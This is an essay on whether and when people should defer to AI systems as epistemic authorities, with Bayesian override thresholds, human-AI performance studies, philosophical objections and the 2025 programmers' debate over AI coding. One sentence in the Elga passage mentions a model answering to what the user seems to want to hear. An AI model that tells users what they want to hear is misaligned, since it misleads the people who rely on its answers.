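It is not obvious how this differs from preemption. Grundmann's own exceptions cover many of the same cases, apart from evidence of bias or repeated errors. He even lets laypeople use logic, so a layperson who finds a contradiction in a biologist's theory may reject the theory without knowing any biology.

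Suppose that the woman and the chatbot have the same facts, but she thinks it has given too much weight to the cracks in the walls. None of Lange's four conditions applies, so under Lange's rule she should defer, as Grundmann would also advise. Lackey would tell her to give her own opinion some weight, though perhaps very little. On this point Lange's rule is closer to preemption than to Lackey's view.

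Lackey argues that preemptionists who let people check an authority against what they already know are in effect accepting weighing. Grundmann replies that such checks use evidence from outside the expert's field, which preemption never excluded. The two sides therefore give the same advice in most cases. They still disagree about whether a layperson's own reading of evidence the expert has already considered should count at all. They also disagree about confidence. On the total evidence view, the woman's own reasons can make her more or less sure of the chatbot's answer even when they don't change which answer she accepts.

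### How strong a private reason must be

Return to the AI that is right 90% of the time and the user who is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds are 27 to 7 that the AI is right. Suppose the user then finds a further reason that played no part in either answer. The strength of this reason is its likelihood ratio, *L*, which is how many times more likely the user would be to find it if their own answer were right than if the AI's were. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives

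odds that the user is right = (7 / 27) × *L*

Overriding the AI pays only if these odds are better than even, so *L* must be more than 27/7, or about 3.9.

Suppose these are the chatbot's and the woman's records of predicting whether jobs will take more than 50 hours. For the next job, the chatbot answers yes and she answers no. She then learns that somebody has recently primed all the walls. In her experience, 60% of the jobs that took less than 50 hours had primed walls, compared with 10% of the longer ones. *L* is therefore 6, and the odds become 42 to 27 in her favor. She now has about a 61% chance of being right, so she should override the chatbot.

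Suppose instead that she had learned only that the owner would move the furniture out, and that owners did this for 50% of the shorter jobs and 25% of the longer ones. *L* is then 2 and her chance of being right is only about 34%, so she should go with the chatbot. But she should be less sure of its answer, because its chance of being right has fallen from 79% to 66%.

The threshold for overriding is the AI's odds of being right divided by the user's:

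(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.7 / 0.3) = 9 / 2.33 ≈ 3.9

For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the threshold is about 42. As systems improve, reasons good enough to override them become rarer. For an AI that is right only 58% of the time, as on the unusual questions in the earlier example, the threshold is about 0.6. A threshold below 1 means the user should prefer their own answer without any further reason, which is why Lange's condition about domains matters so much.

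Most people haven't counted primed walls, so they have to guess *L*. They are likely to guess too high if they resemble the clinicians who found too many exceptions to Meehl's formulas.

The calculation also assumes that the reason is new. If the woman always checks for primer before she makes an estimate, her 70% record already reflects what she finds, and she can't count it again. Similarly, if she told the chatbot about the primer and it still answered yes, its answer already takes the primer into account.

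Shared sources cause the same problem when the two agree. If their errors are independent, agreement raises the odds that the answer is right to 63 to 3, or 21 to 1. But if she got her answer from a popular guide to house painting and the chatbot is repeating the same guide, her agreement adds nothing, and the odds stay at about the chatbot's own 9 to 1. Jäger objects that the charge of double counting is hard to state precisely. If she learns that an expert holds a belief partly because of a reason she already had, *r*, he argues, she gains new evidence that *r* is a good reason. He is right about that, but someone talking to a chatbot seldom learns which sources its answer depends on.

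### Formal principles of deference

Philosophers have also stated what it is to defer in terms of probability. In the 1980s Haim Gaifman defined an expert function, which is a source whose probabilities you would adopt if you learned them. If you learn that the source gives a claim a probability of 80%, you give it 80% too:

Pr(claim | the expert's probability for the claim is *x*) = *x*

This is close to preemption. It goes wrong when you know something relevant that the source doesn't, because you would be ignoring your own evidence.

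*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) describes an adviser whom you treat as a guru. You defer completely to the guru's way of judging evidence, but you may know things the guru does not. You should therefore believe roughly what you expect the guru would believe if given your extra evidence. You often have to imagine what a human adviser would conclude, but you can usually type the evidence into a chatbot and read its answer. This works only if the model responds to the evidence and not to what you seem to want to hear.

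Gaifman's principle also fails for sources that are unsure how good their own judgment is. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and four colleagues proposed a weaker principle that works for such sources. Under this principle, if you learn that the source's estimate of a quantity is at least a certain value, your own estimate should be at least that value too. They proved that you trust a source in this way about every quantity if and only if you would let it make any decision for you, expecting to do at least as well as if you had chosen yourself. You can trust a source this much without always adopting its exact estimate.

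Bayesian reasoning leads a person to adopt exactly the same view as an authority only in special cases. Jäger notes that how far they should move toward the authority's view depends on what they thought of the claim beforehand and how trustworthy they consider the authority.

### Whether people can do the weighing

All this assumes that people can tell strong reasons from weak ones. Researchers can test whether they do by comparing people who use an AI with people working alone and with the AI working alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where people do better with the AI than without it, from synergy, where people and the AI together do better than either alone.

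In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives one case in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help closed most of the gap, but these people would have done better still by accepting all of its answers.

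The average hid some large differences. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses came in decision-making tasks and the gains in creating content. When people were better than the AI to begin with, people and AI together did better than either alone. The experiments published in 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, so the losses might have been disappearing.

Newer evidence suggests that they have not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.35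 standard deviations. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

These figures have limits. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were probably well behind today's. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves. Comparing the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone in the same experiment is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the better one may have been lucky. But some gaps are probably too large to be due to luck. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors had a median score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

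These results favor preemption as practical advice for someone who has no special information and uses a system that is clearly better at the task. They do not refute the total evidence view, which concerns what people should believe rather than how well they weigh their reasons. Also, when an experiment gives a person and an AI the same materials, the person has few private reasons that could justify overriding the AI's answer.

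Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better on both measures when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so an experiment is needed to confirm this result, but it is what one would expect from the override threshold. If the woman measures the rooms and checks the walls for primer, she gives the chatbot facts it could not have had, whereas only second-guessing its total adds a less reliable estimate to a more reliable one.

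## The case that an AI cannot be an epistemic authority

Preemption and the total evidence view differ on what to do with an authority's answer, but under both, an AI could be an authority if it were accurate enough. Some philosophers accept that a chatbot can be right far more often than its user but deny that this makes it an authority, because they think deference requires more than accuracy. If they are right, the woman with the house may use the chatbot's answer of 60 hours as she would use a reading from a tape measure, but she cannot defer to the chatbot as she might to an experienced decorator.

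### Expertise and understanding

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, oppose the idea that people have an obligation to rely on an AI because its predictions are highly accurate. They draw on virtue epistemology, which judges beliefs by the intellectual abilities and character of whoever holds them. In outline, they argue:

1. An expert must understand the domain and exercise intellectual abilities in it.
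2. AI systems lack the necessary relation to understanding and do not show those abilities.
3. So AI systems are not experts, however accurate they are.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise. Goldman defines an expert in terms of true beliefs, so a very accurate AI would come close to meeting his definition. Accuracy would be insufficient only if understanding were a separate requirement.

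The best reason to require understanding is that it helps a source with unfamiliar cases. A decorator who knows why damp plaster slows a job will expect trouble in a damp house, even if she has never painted one. A program that has only learned how hours vary with the number of rooms will not, though its record so far may be as good as hers. But this difference should make the program measurably less accurate on unusual houses. If it did as well as the decorator there too, its lack of understanding would not matter to a customer who only wanted the right figure. Understanding is therefore valuable evidence of reliability, especially because nobody can test a system on everything, but it is not the only possible evidence.

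The second premise is harder to defend than it was in 2024. Since then, physicists have had to correct some of their own solutions after seeing GPT-6 Astra's. If understanding means being able to solve new problems and explain the solutions, such a system has a good deal of it. The system may have none if understanding requires a conscious grasp of the subject, but then it is unclear why someone who wants a correct calculation should care about understanding.

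Even if both premises are true, they are only about expertise, and a source can be an authority for someone without being an expert, like the grandmother who knows how fish breathe. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary by a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine accept that AI can have "weak authority" in certain contexts. They also argue that a person who successfully makes an AI part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be an expert and an authority.

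That idea works in a hospital, where a patient can defer to a radiologist who uses AI. It does not help the woman at home, who has no expert between her and the chatbot. If she forms a hybrid with it herself, she becomes part of the authority she wanted to consult.

*Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) traces doctors' authority to the scientific method behind medical practice and argues that medical AI uses a different method. If so, patients cannot simply transfer their trust in doctors to medical AI, though it might still earn trust through tests of its own.

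### Giving one's word

A decorator who says that a job will take 60 hours is also giving her word. Philosophers call this testimony, and most think it requires an intention to communicate. Bell (2026) argues in a philosophy thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, that we should presume for now that AI systems have no intentions, because an intention is a mental state. Epistemic authorities are usually thought to inform people through testimony, so an AI that cannot testify is not an authority in that sense.

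Giving one's word has practical consequences. If the job takes 90 hours, the customer can ask the decorator to explain, demand some money back and warn the neighbors. The decorator knows this in advance, so she has a reason to be careful and to admit when she is unsure. The chatbot lacks this reason because it has no business to lose.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, applies this kind of argument to research teams, whose members often cannot check one another's work. Philosophers of science largely agree that such teams need trust as well as reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Since an AI cannot be held responsible, scientists can rely on it but cannot trust it. Koskinen describes several responses, such as treating the AI as a quasi-agent, or treating the scientist and the AI as one extended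 agent for which the scientist takes responsibility, but she finds no existing account satisfactory.

Someone's word is valuable partly as evidence, because people who will be held responsible for their mistakes have a reason to avoid them. But a record of thirty accurate estimates is also evidence, and probably better evidence. Someone's word also gives you a person to turn to when things go wrong, which a good record cannot provide. Without that remedy, the woman has a reason to leave some slack in her schedule, but not to expect the job to take a different number of hours.

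An organization can also take responsibility for a machine's output. When an automated voice at a railway station announces a platform, passengers believe it, and they blame the railway company if it is wrong. Chatbot makers could accept the same responsibility for their products' answers, but they commonly warn users to check important information instead.

### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, everything in it that matters for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits mean the person could never know all of it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain opacity in terms of access and checking. A computer may discard its intermediate steps too quickly for anyone to see them, and even a complete record may be too long for anyone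 to check. By contrast, somebody who knows a computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that just prints "hello world".

Even the makers of the largest AI models cannot tell why a model gave a particular answer, though they can inspect the billions of numbers inside it. Skeptics argue that if we cannot check the steps that led to a result, we are not justified in believing it.

Opacity can also hide unacceptable grounds for a decision. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, notes that a system for judging applicants might combine facts such as zip code and university in a way that amounts to judging them by race, even though its designers removed race from the data. Applicants who cannot see the grounds cannot object to them. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* describes Chan's argument that even a reliable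 medical system may undermine respectful care if doctors cannot explain its decisions to patients. London replies that doctors make many sound decisions without a full causal explanation, and that proven performance can matter more.

A chatbot that gives reasons is less opaque in one way, because the woman can judge whether its reasons support 60 hours. But she cannot tell whether the chatbot used them to reach that figure. This does not matter if the reasons alone persuade her, but it does matter for any part she has to take on trust.

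### Reliability without access

Durán and Formanek answer the skeptical argument with a version of Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose inner workings the drinker does not need to see. One good cup could be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

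Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. That is too permissive for science, where researchers have to defend their methods, so Durán and Formanek add a requirement. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a researcher need not check every step of a simulation but must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They identify four sources of such reasons:

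- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models give the same result. One team compared a simulation that represented individual Italians during an epidemic with another built on linked populations.
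- **A history of successes and failures.**
- **Expert knowledge**, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

Each source must itself be reliable. A simulation that depends on random starting positions cannot be trusted if its random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

They wrote about computer simulations but thought much of their account could extend to other uses of computers. A chatbot satisfies their account only partly. Programmers can verify that the software runs as designed, but no set of equations defines the correct answer to every question a user might ask. Agreement between chatbots is weak evidence of robustness if they learned from the same material. The remaining evidence is mostly validation, through benchmarks and trials, and the system's history.

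Ross answers the worry about opacity by pointing out that human experts are opaque too. A patient would need something like a medical education to fully understand a doctor's reasoning. People who know nothing about nuclear reactions can still reasonably believe that living near a certain power plant is safe. Ross draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson can be justified in believing an expert even if they haven't done the inquiry, couldn't do it, and couldn't assess the expert's evidence.

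Ross adapts these conditions to decide when opaque AI is acceptable where its decisions could do serious harm. It is acceptable only if neither people nor transparent systems have already done the task at the required scale, no transparent system could practically do it, and the opaque system cannot be explained satisfactorily in the time available. Ross thinks that many existing uses of opaque AI may fail these minimum conditions.

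The comparison between AI and human experts is weak in one respect, which is that possibly nobody can follow how an AI reaches its answers. A cardiologist's patients can't follow her reasoning, but other cardiologists can, and they can question her and help decide whether she keeps her license. Specialists can learn a good deal by checking an AI's answers and stated reasons, but they cannot examine how it arrived at them.

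Ross says that we trust human experts largely because institutions certify them, and that these institutions earned our confidence over a long time. She tentatively suggests counting epochs, or passes through an AI's training data, as a substitute for that history. This is not convincing, because going through the same data again does not test a system on new cases. She also suggests building several systems with different designs and data and seeing whether they agree, which is a better idea.

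### Changing the definition, or treating the AI as if it were a speaker

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald observes that people defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify, so he defines an authority by its function. As Bell paraphrases it, an authority is something that provides indications of the truth strong enough that a person should believe what they suggest. An AI can do that without understanding anything or intending to communicate.

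Bell objects that this definition would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Adding Jäger's requirement that an authority be able and prepared to help would exclude trees, but someone would then have to explain in what sense a chatbot is "prepared" to help. Bell's more important objection is that redefining authority answers few of the questions people have. If two chatbots disagree, calling both authorities does not help the user choose between them.

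Bell proposes that philosophers keep the ordinary concepts and reason about an AI as if it were a human speaker, without supposing that it is one. This is like using a model in science. It works only if the AI resembles the speaker in the features that produce whatever we want to know about, and no known difference between them would break that connection.

When two human experts disagree, for example, a layperson can compare their records, look for signs of bias and find out what other experts think. These checks help show who is likely to be right whether or not the source has intentions, so they also apply to chatbots. But the comparison with human experts fails if the woman wants to know whom to blame for a bad estimate, because blame depends on features that a chatbot lacks. Bell also warns that human speakers are a poor model for understanding how an AI's construction or training affects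 its answers.

Bell's method explains why the argument from testimony seems correct but irrelevant. The difference between people and AI that the argument relies on is real, but it matters much more for responsibility than for belief.

### Thermometers and calculators

Suppose a father feels his son's forehead and thinks the boy has no fever, but the thermometer shows 39.5°C (103°F). He will probably abandon his own impression entirely rather than average the two. Yet nobody thinks the thermometer understands fevers or vouches for its reading, and the father may not know how it works. So even if a chatbot is only an instrument, it does not follow that we should rely on it any less.

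The important difference is what people know about the instrument. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people do not usually treat calculators, clocks or measuring instruments as authorities the way they treat doctors. It also argues that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. The father knows that the thermometer measures temperature and does not show what is causing the fever.

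A calculator is reliable even on sums that nobody has tried on it, because it uses one method for all of them. A chatbot's accuracy varies from one kind of question to another, so calling it an instrument should make users more insistent on knowing which kinds it has been tested on.

*AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* reports interviews with obstetricians and midwives about AI that interprets recordings of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. The clinicians did not regard the AI as an authority. They wanted it to be reliable, and if it was, they would include its readings in their decisions while keeping authority themselves. But there would be little point in including a reliable reading if it never changed their minds.

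Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI could be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". That seems right for chatbots. The woman can take a number from one as she would from a gauge, but she can also ask why it allowed for two coats and argue with the answer. Bell suggests that there may be no fact about what an epistemic authority is, only different definitions. If so, the definition matters less than whether the source is reliable on the question at hand and what the user can do if it is wrong.

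### Autonomy

A different objection is that AI could weaken people's control over their own beliefs even if its answers are accurate. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, calls this control epistemic agency and argues that AI can make it harder for people to revise their beliefs. He uses another philosopher's example of Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and believed that white people were superior. She has learned that no scientific evidence supports this, and she wants to stop believing it.

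Coeckelbergh describes three ways in which AI could hinder a person who is trying to give up racist views. Political manipulators could use it to target her with propaganda. Social media algorithms could show her mostly people who share her old views. AI could also present her with a statistical link between skin color and success in her society, without the causal knowledge that would explain it, which could tempt her to treat the correlation as support for racism.

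Claire remains free to change her mind in all three cases, but doing so takes more effort. Coeckelbergh compares this to a supermarket that puts certain products in prominent places. Customers can still buy anything, but the layout influences what they choose.

His argument shows how AI could hinder belief revision, but he doesn't establish how often this happens. His examples mostly concern social media. A chatbot could also help Claire by explaining why the correlation does not support her old belief, depending on how it was built and what she asked.

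The usual reply to worries about autonomy is that people have always depended on experts. On Hardwig's view, a layperson who insists on her own judgment over a genuine expert's is less rational than one who defers. Zagzebski reconciles authority with autonomy in a similar way, since choosing a good doctor and believing her is one way of being in charge of one's beliefs. Coeckelbergh does not ask for complete independence either, and says that people need not question all their beliefs and sometimes should not question a particular one.

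This reply answers the claim that deference is incompatible with autonomy, but it does not fully answer Coeckelbergh, who is concerned with whether people can change their minds later. Dependence on doctors leaves room for autonomy partly because a patient can get a second opinion, read about cases where doctors were wrong, and switch to another doctor. If she used one chatbot to find the second opinion, summarize those cases and recommend the new doctor, she could still do all of this, but a single system would influence every step. Some AI makers have written rules for their models about preserving users' independence. Users can also protect it by consulting some sources without going through the same AI.

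### Who answers for an error, and what the user still has to think about

When a layperson reasonably relies on a human expert who turns out to be wrong, we usually hold the expert responsible for the advice. If the advice comes from an AI, responsibility has to fall on people rather than on the AI. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to a system that is incapable of ethical judgment. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors expected physicians to remain responsible even when they delegate tasks to AI, though some worried that the opacity of AI could make it unclear who is responsible.

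*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about research that uses technologies integrating AI with a person's mind. Researchers who outsource work to these technologies remain just as responsible for mistakes in what they report, although the designers may sometimes share the responsibility. This is sensible because readers cannot know which parts the researcher left to a machine.

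A person can be responsible for an error even if it was reasonable to believe it. If the woman promises a client that the work will take 60 hours and it takes 90, she has to deal with the client, even if the chatbot had an excellent record and she had every reason to believe its estimate. Calling the chatbot an authority would not excuse her from the promise. Its maker would also have no excuse if they knew that it underestimated the work on large houses and sold it for that purpose anyway, even if they called it a tool.

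Holding users responsible is less fair when they cannot check the system's output. A doctor who must answer for every decision may also be tempted to override a system more accurate than she is, because the decision will then at least be her own. Institutions that want people to use accurate systems therefore need to decide in advance what counts as reasonable reliance and who is liable when it leads to harm.

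The user should still think about the question, but doesn't necessarily have to answer it independently. Bell notes that a careless adaptation of Hardwig's conditions would let people defer on any task that nobody has done yet, even one they could easily do themselves. He considers this shirking responsibility. People should check an answer if doing so takes a minute and a mistake would be serious.

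For the woman, that means checking that the chatbot counted the rooms correctly, that its record covers houses like this one, and that she has told it about her shoulder. The father likewise has to put the thermometer in the right place and wait for the beep. Neither has to work out the answer from scratch.

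## Enthusiasts and critics on what personal experience of AI shows

The woman needs a record of the chatbot's answers to check whether it covers houses like this one. Most people who use AI don't have an orderly record. They remember roughly how well it has worked for them, and they hear about their colleagues' experiences. In 2025 several well-known programmers argued in public over whether such experience is evidence of what AI can do. Programming should be a favorable case for learning from experience, because programmers can often see when their programs fail.

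### A skeptic's experiment

Early that year Kenton Varda, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, had Anthropic's AI model Claude write most of a library, code that other programmers use in their own programs. The library handles OAuth, a standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another without sharing their password. Mistakes in such code can let attackers into people's accounts.

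In the notes that Cloudflare (2025) published with the code, Varda says he was an AI skeptic who tried to confirm his skepticism and proved himself wrong. He expected terrible code that he could laugh at, but he found it fairly good, and Claude fixed the faults when he told it to. He stresses that security experts reviewed every line and compared the code with the published standards.

Varda also estimated, in a forum comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, that the library took him a few days and would have taken weeks, maybe months, by hand. He called it a pretty ideal case, since the standard was well known and clearly specified, and said AI had not saved him much time on Cloudflare's main runtime software, which he knows very well. A reader called srhtftw checked the dated history of changes and objected that the work had stretched over about three weeks, so AI had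 perhaps let Varda do in one month what would have taken two. Varda answered that he had done most of it on about five separate days, between other duties. They could not settle the matter, because nobody had timed him writing the same library without AI.

The library also had a security flaw. An OAuth server has to check that the address it sends the user back to belongs to the application, and this one omitted the more important of two such checks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, calls this a basic and well-known mistake and says the library's author knew about the requirement, thought about it a lot and then forgot to make sure the check was there. A missing check is hard to notice when reading code line by line. Claude made another serious mistake, which Varda caught. Neil Madden, who reviewed the library in *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded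 OAuth library* (2025), thought that someone with less experience of cryptographic code would probably have missed it.

### The case for believing users

Thomas Ptacek, a programmer at the hosting company Fly.io, made the best-known case from experience that June in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (Ptacek, 2025). He argues that many skeptics have not tried the tools enthusiasts use, and have instead asked a chatbot for code, pasted it into their editor and watched it fail. Enthusiasts use coding agents, which compile the code the model writes, run tests on it and pass any errors back to the model for another attempt. If the model invents a function that doesn't exist, the compiler rejects it, so Ptacek considers such inventions more or less a solved problem in programming. He still reads every line of the code and edits almost all of it before accepting it.

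Ptacek's other evidence is anecdotal. He once gave a model the logs from a failing computer that his team had been complaining about for months, and it found a storage fault within seconds. A friend also told him that colleagues who didn't use AI seemed to be making no progress. Ptacek says the friend has "no reason to lie".

A few days later Tim Bray, a veteran programmer who helped create the XML data format, mostly agreed. In *My AI Angst*, Bray (2025) says that talented programmers whose integrity he trusts keep telling him that AI helps them, and that "the probability that they're all lying or being fooled seems very low." But he also criticizes AI in the same essay, calling it toxic for education and objecting that his colleagues ignore its financial cost and carbon emissions.

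Ptacek and Bray understate the case for users' reports. Users know their own tasks, and a study's average may not apply to them. Suppose a trial finds that AI makes no difference on average, because it saves two hours on each of half the tasks and wastes two hours on each of the rest. A programmer who has learned which tasks AI speeds up can use it only for those and save two hours on each. Varda's distinction between the OAuth library and the runtime software looks like this kind of knowledge.

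Programmers also get feedback, which participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed to tell a good adviser from a bad one. A programmer can learn from failed tests that the code doesn't work, but not whether she would have finished sooner without AI.

Users also try new models before researchers have studied them. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, warned that companies were exaggerating what AI agents could do (Fortune, 2025). Over the December break he tried the latest models and could not remember when he had last corrected one. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him telling people who had formed their view earlier that "you really had to look again". In early January Willison (2026) wrote that it "genuinely feels to me" as if the models released the previous November had crossed a threshold and could now solve much harder coding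 problems. A careful trial of those models would barely have had time to recruit participants by then.

Such early reports are rough. Willison (2026) writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the model considered best changed five times that November, and that people judged mostly on "vibes". The blogger Ludicity raises a better objection in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, asking why, if AI coding only became good in the last six months, as Ptacek implies, its enthusiasts sounded exactly the same before that. People who praise every model tell us little about any of them. By that standard Karpathy is a better witness than most, because he was unimpressed in October and impressed in December. So is Max Woolf, a skeptic about coding agents who, according to Willison, was persuaded after giving them increasingly ambitious projects.

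### Bjarnason's case against self-experiment

Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer who has written a book on the risks of generative AI, thinks all of this is gossip. *Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk* begins with Varda's library, which one person built with nothing to compare it with. We have only Varda's word that it was faster than writing the code himself. We don't know whether adapting an existing library would have been better, or whether another approach would have produced better code. Varda may also have been lucky, since a model can produce good code on one attempt and bad code on the next. Bjarnason compares the project to a blog post by someone who took echinacea, a herbal remedy, and got over a cold.

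He makes the same comparison with homeopathy, which treats illness with substances diluted until little or nothing of them remains. A friend recommends it, you try it for a cold, and you get better. You seem to recover faster than usual, though you have never measured how long your colds last. You become less skeptical, although you would have recovered anyway. You may also have taken a risk without noticing, because an untreated cold occasionally turns into pneumonia.

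Bjarnason attributes the mistake to subjective validation, the tendency to accept a statement as correct because it has personal meaning for us. In the classic demonstration, from 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality profile. Each student believed the profile was individual, and they rated it as highly accurate. Bjarnason thinks that using AI on our own projects has a similar effect, because results from our own work feel right and coincidences look like cause and effect.

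Bjarnason thinks intelligence doesn't protect people from being fooled, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they already want to believe. He traces this conviction to his teens, when he knew a lot about electronics but a good salesman still sold him a bad CD player. He says sincerity doesn't help either, since plenty of honest and talented people believe in psychics and go on to convince others. Bray thought it improbable that so many colleagues were being fooled, but Bjarnason calls the odds "extraordinarily high".

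Bjarnason does not think Bray was irrational. Drawing on the anthropologist Dan Sperber, he argues that people often hold beliefs they only half understand, and that this is reasonable if they have grounds to trust the source. Bray was deferring to his colleagues about AI much as a patient defers to a doctor. Bjarnason thinks such deference is normally sensible but a mistake here, because the colleagues are in no position to know.

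Bjarnason, in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, reduces the argument to four connected claims:

1. Individuals can hardly assess AI by trying it, because it triggers biases and because its harms are unevenly spread.
2. Research on software and productivity is very poor, and much of it is marketing.
3. So much money and so many institutions depend on AI that we have to assume bias in every study.
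4. When people only half understand a technology they rely on their peers, who are now almost certain to be wrong or biased about this one.

### What the homeopathy comparison covers

Unlike a cold, which goes away by itself, a software library has to be written. If Claude produces several thousand lines of code that run and pass their tests, that one case is enough to show that AI can produce such code, and no comparison group is needed. Bjarnason's analogy works much better against the claim that AI saves time or that its code is as good as an expert's, since both claims depend on what would have happened without AI. Varda never observed that, and his exchange with srhtftw shows how far apart two reasonable estimates of it can be.

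Subjective validation is also a better explanation of some reports than of others. Forer's profiles persuaded his students because they were vague enough to fit anyone. A chatbot's comments on someone's character or business plan can be just as vague, but a compiler does not accept code because the programmer finds it meaningful. Nor did Varda see what he hoped to see, if we believe him about his motives. (Converted skeptics are also common in advertisements for miracle cures, so his story does not prove much alone.)

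In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes a type of first-hand report that avoids most of these problems. Luu admits to biases from a decade at a company whose testing methods happen to suit AI. Luu recommended fuzzing, which means feeding a program many strange inputs to see what breaks. A doubtful reader tried it with Claude and found several kinds of bug. Other people can reproduce a bug regardless of what its finder hoped or felt.

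Bjarnason's argument is strong for rare harms. If the chatbot makes a ruinous mistake on 1% of jobs, the woman has a 74% chance of seeing none in thirty jobs (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and she will then sincerely report that it has never let her down. If a thousand decorators do thirty jobs each, they will see about 300 ruinous mistakes in total, but nearly three-quarters of the decorators will see none and have only good things to say.

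### How much ten friends add to one

Bray's argument assumes that people's errors are independent. Suppose that a coding tool saves no time, and that each programmer who tries it has a 30% chance of thinking it does. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten programmers are all fooled is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, which would justify Bray's confidence.

But suppose the errors can share a cause. There is a 20% chance that something about working with AI makes all the programmers feel faster when they aren't, perhaps because watching a machine write code is less tiring than writing it. Otherwise, each programmer has an independent 12.5% chance of being wrong. Any one of them is still wrong 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3), but the chance that all ten are wrong has risen from 6 in a million to 20%.

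To judge how strong the reports are as evidence, we can assume that programmers always notice when a tool saves them time, and that Bray initially thought the tool was as likely to work as not.

| What Bray hears | Chance of hearing it if the tool saves no time | Chance that the tool saves time, given the reports |
|---|---|---|
| One favorable report | 30% | 77% |
| Ten, with independent errors | 0.0006% | over 99.99% |
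| Ten, with a possible shared cause | 20% | 83% |

If the friends' reports may share a cause, hearing from nine more friends raises Bray's confidence only from 77% to 83%, and hearing from a thousand more would not raise it any further. Still, 83% is well above the 50% he started from, so on these numbers the reports are more than gossip. If Bjarnason is right and the chance of a shared illusion is more like 90%, the reports raise Bray's confidence only to 53%.

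The two men therefore disagree mainly about how common the illusion is, and neither offers a measurement. Unfavorable reports give some indication. Varda noticed that AI wasn't saving him much time on the runtime software, which suggests that the illusion doesn't affect everybody. Measuring how common it is among programmers would require experiments that time them.

Bray's sample is also skewed towards people who had something to say, which would matter even if their errors were independent. If he knows 200 programmers and 30% of them wrongly believe the tool works, 60 of them would tell him that it does. It would not be surprising if he trusted ten of those 60.

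### The cost of waiting for studies

Bjarnason advises holding off on AI until impartial researchers have studied it, as we do with a promising new drug. He says we can't yet tell whether we have another thalidomide, which caused terrible birth defects, another paracetamol, which is dangerous in overdose, or another penicillin, which loses its effect when people overuse it. But the world is much better off for having paracetamol and penicillin. A long delay would have prevented the harm from thalidomide, but people whom penicillin saved would have died.

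Whether to wait depends on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom. Bjarnason applies this standard to TypeScript, a variant of the JavaScript programming language. He says the arguments for and against it are almost all anecdotes, but he doesn't mind programmers choosing it on that basis, because a wrong choice is relatively harmless. Mistakes in some uses of AI are also relatively harmless. If the woman lets a chatbot plan a small job and it plans badly, she loses an afternoon. A programmer who tries an agent on a throwaway script risks about as much. Using AI for a security library that thousands of strangers will depend on, or for a hospital's records system, requires stronger evidence.

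Bjarnason could fairly answer the complaint that studies lag behind new models by saying that companies don't earn our trust by replacing their products faster than anyone can test them. But if products change that fast, waiting for studies may mean waiting indefinitely, and people have to decide in the meantime with the evidence they have.

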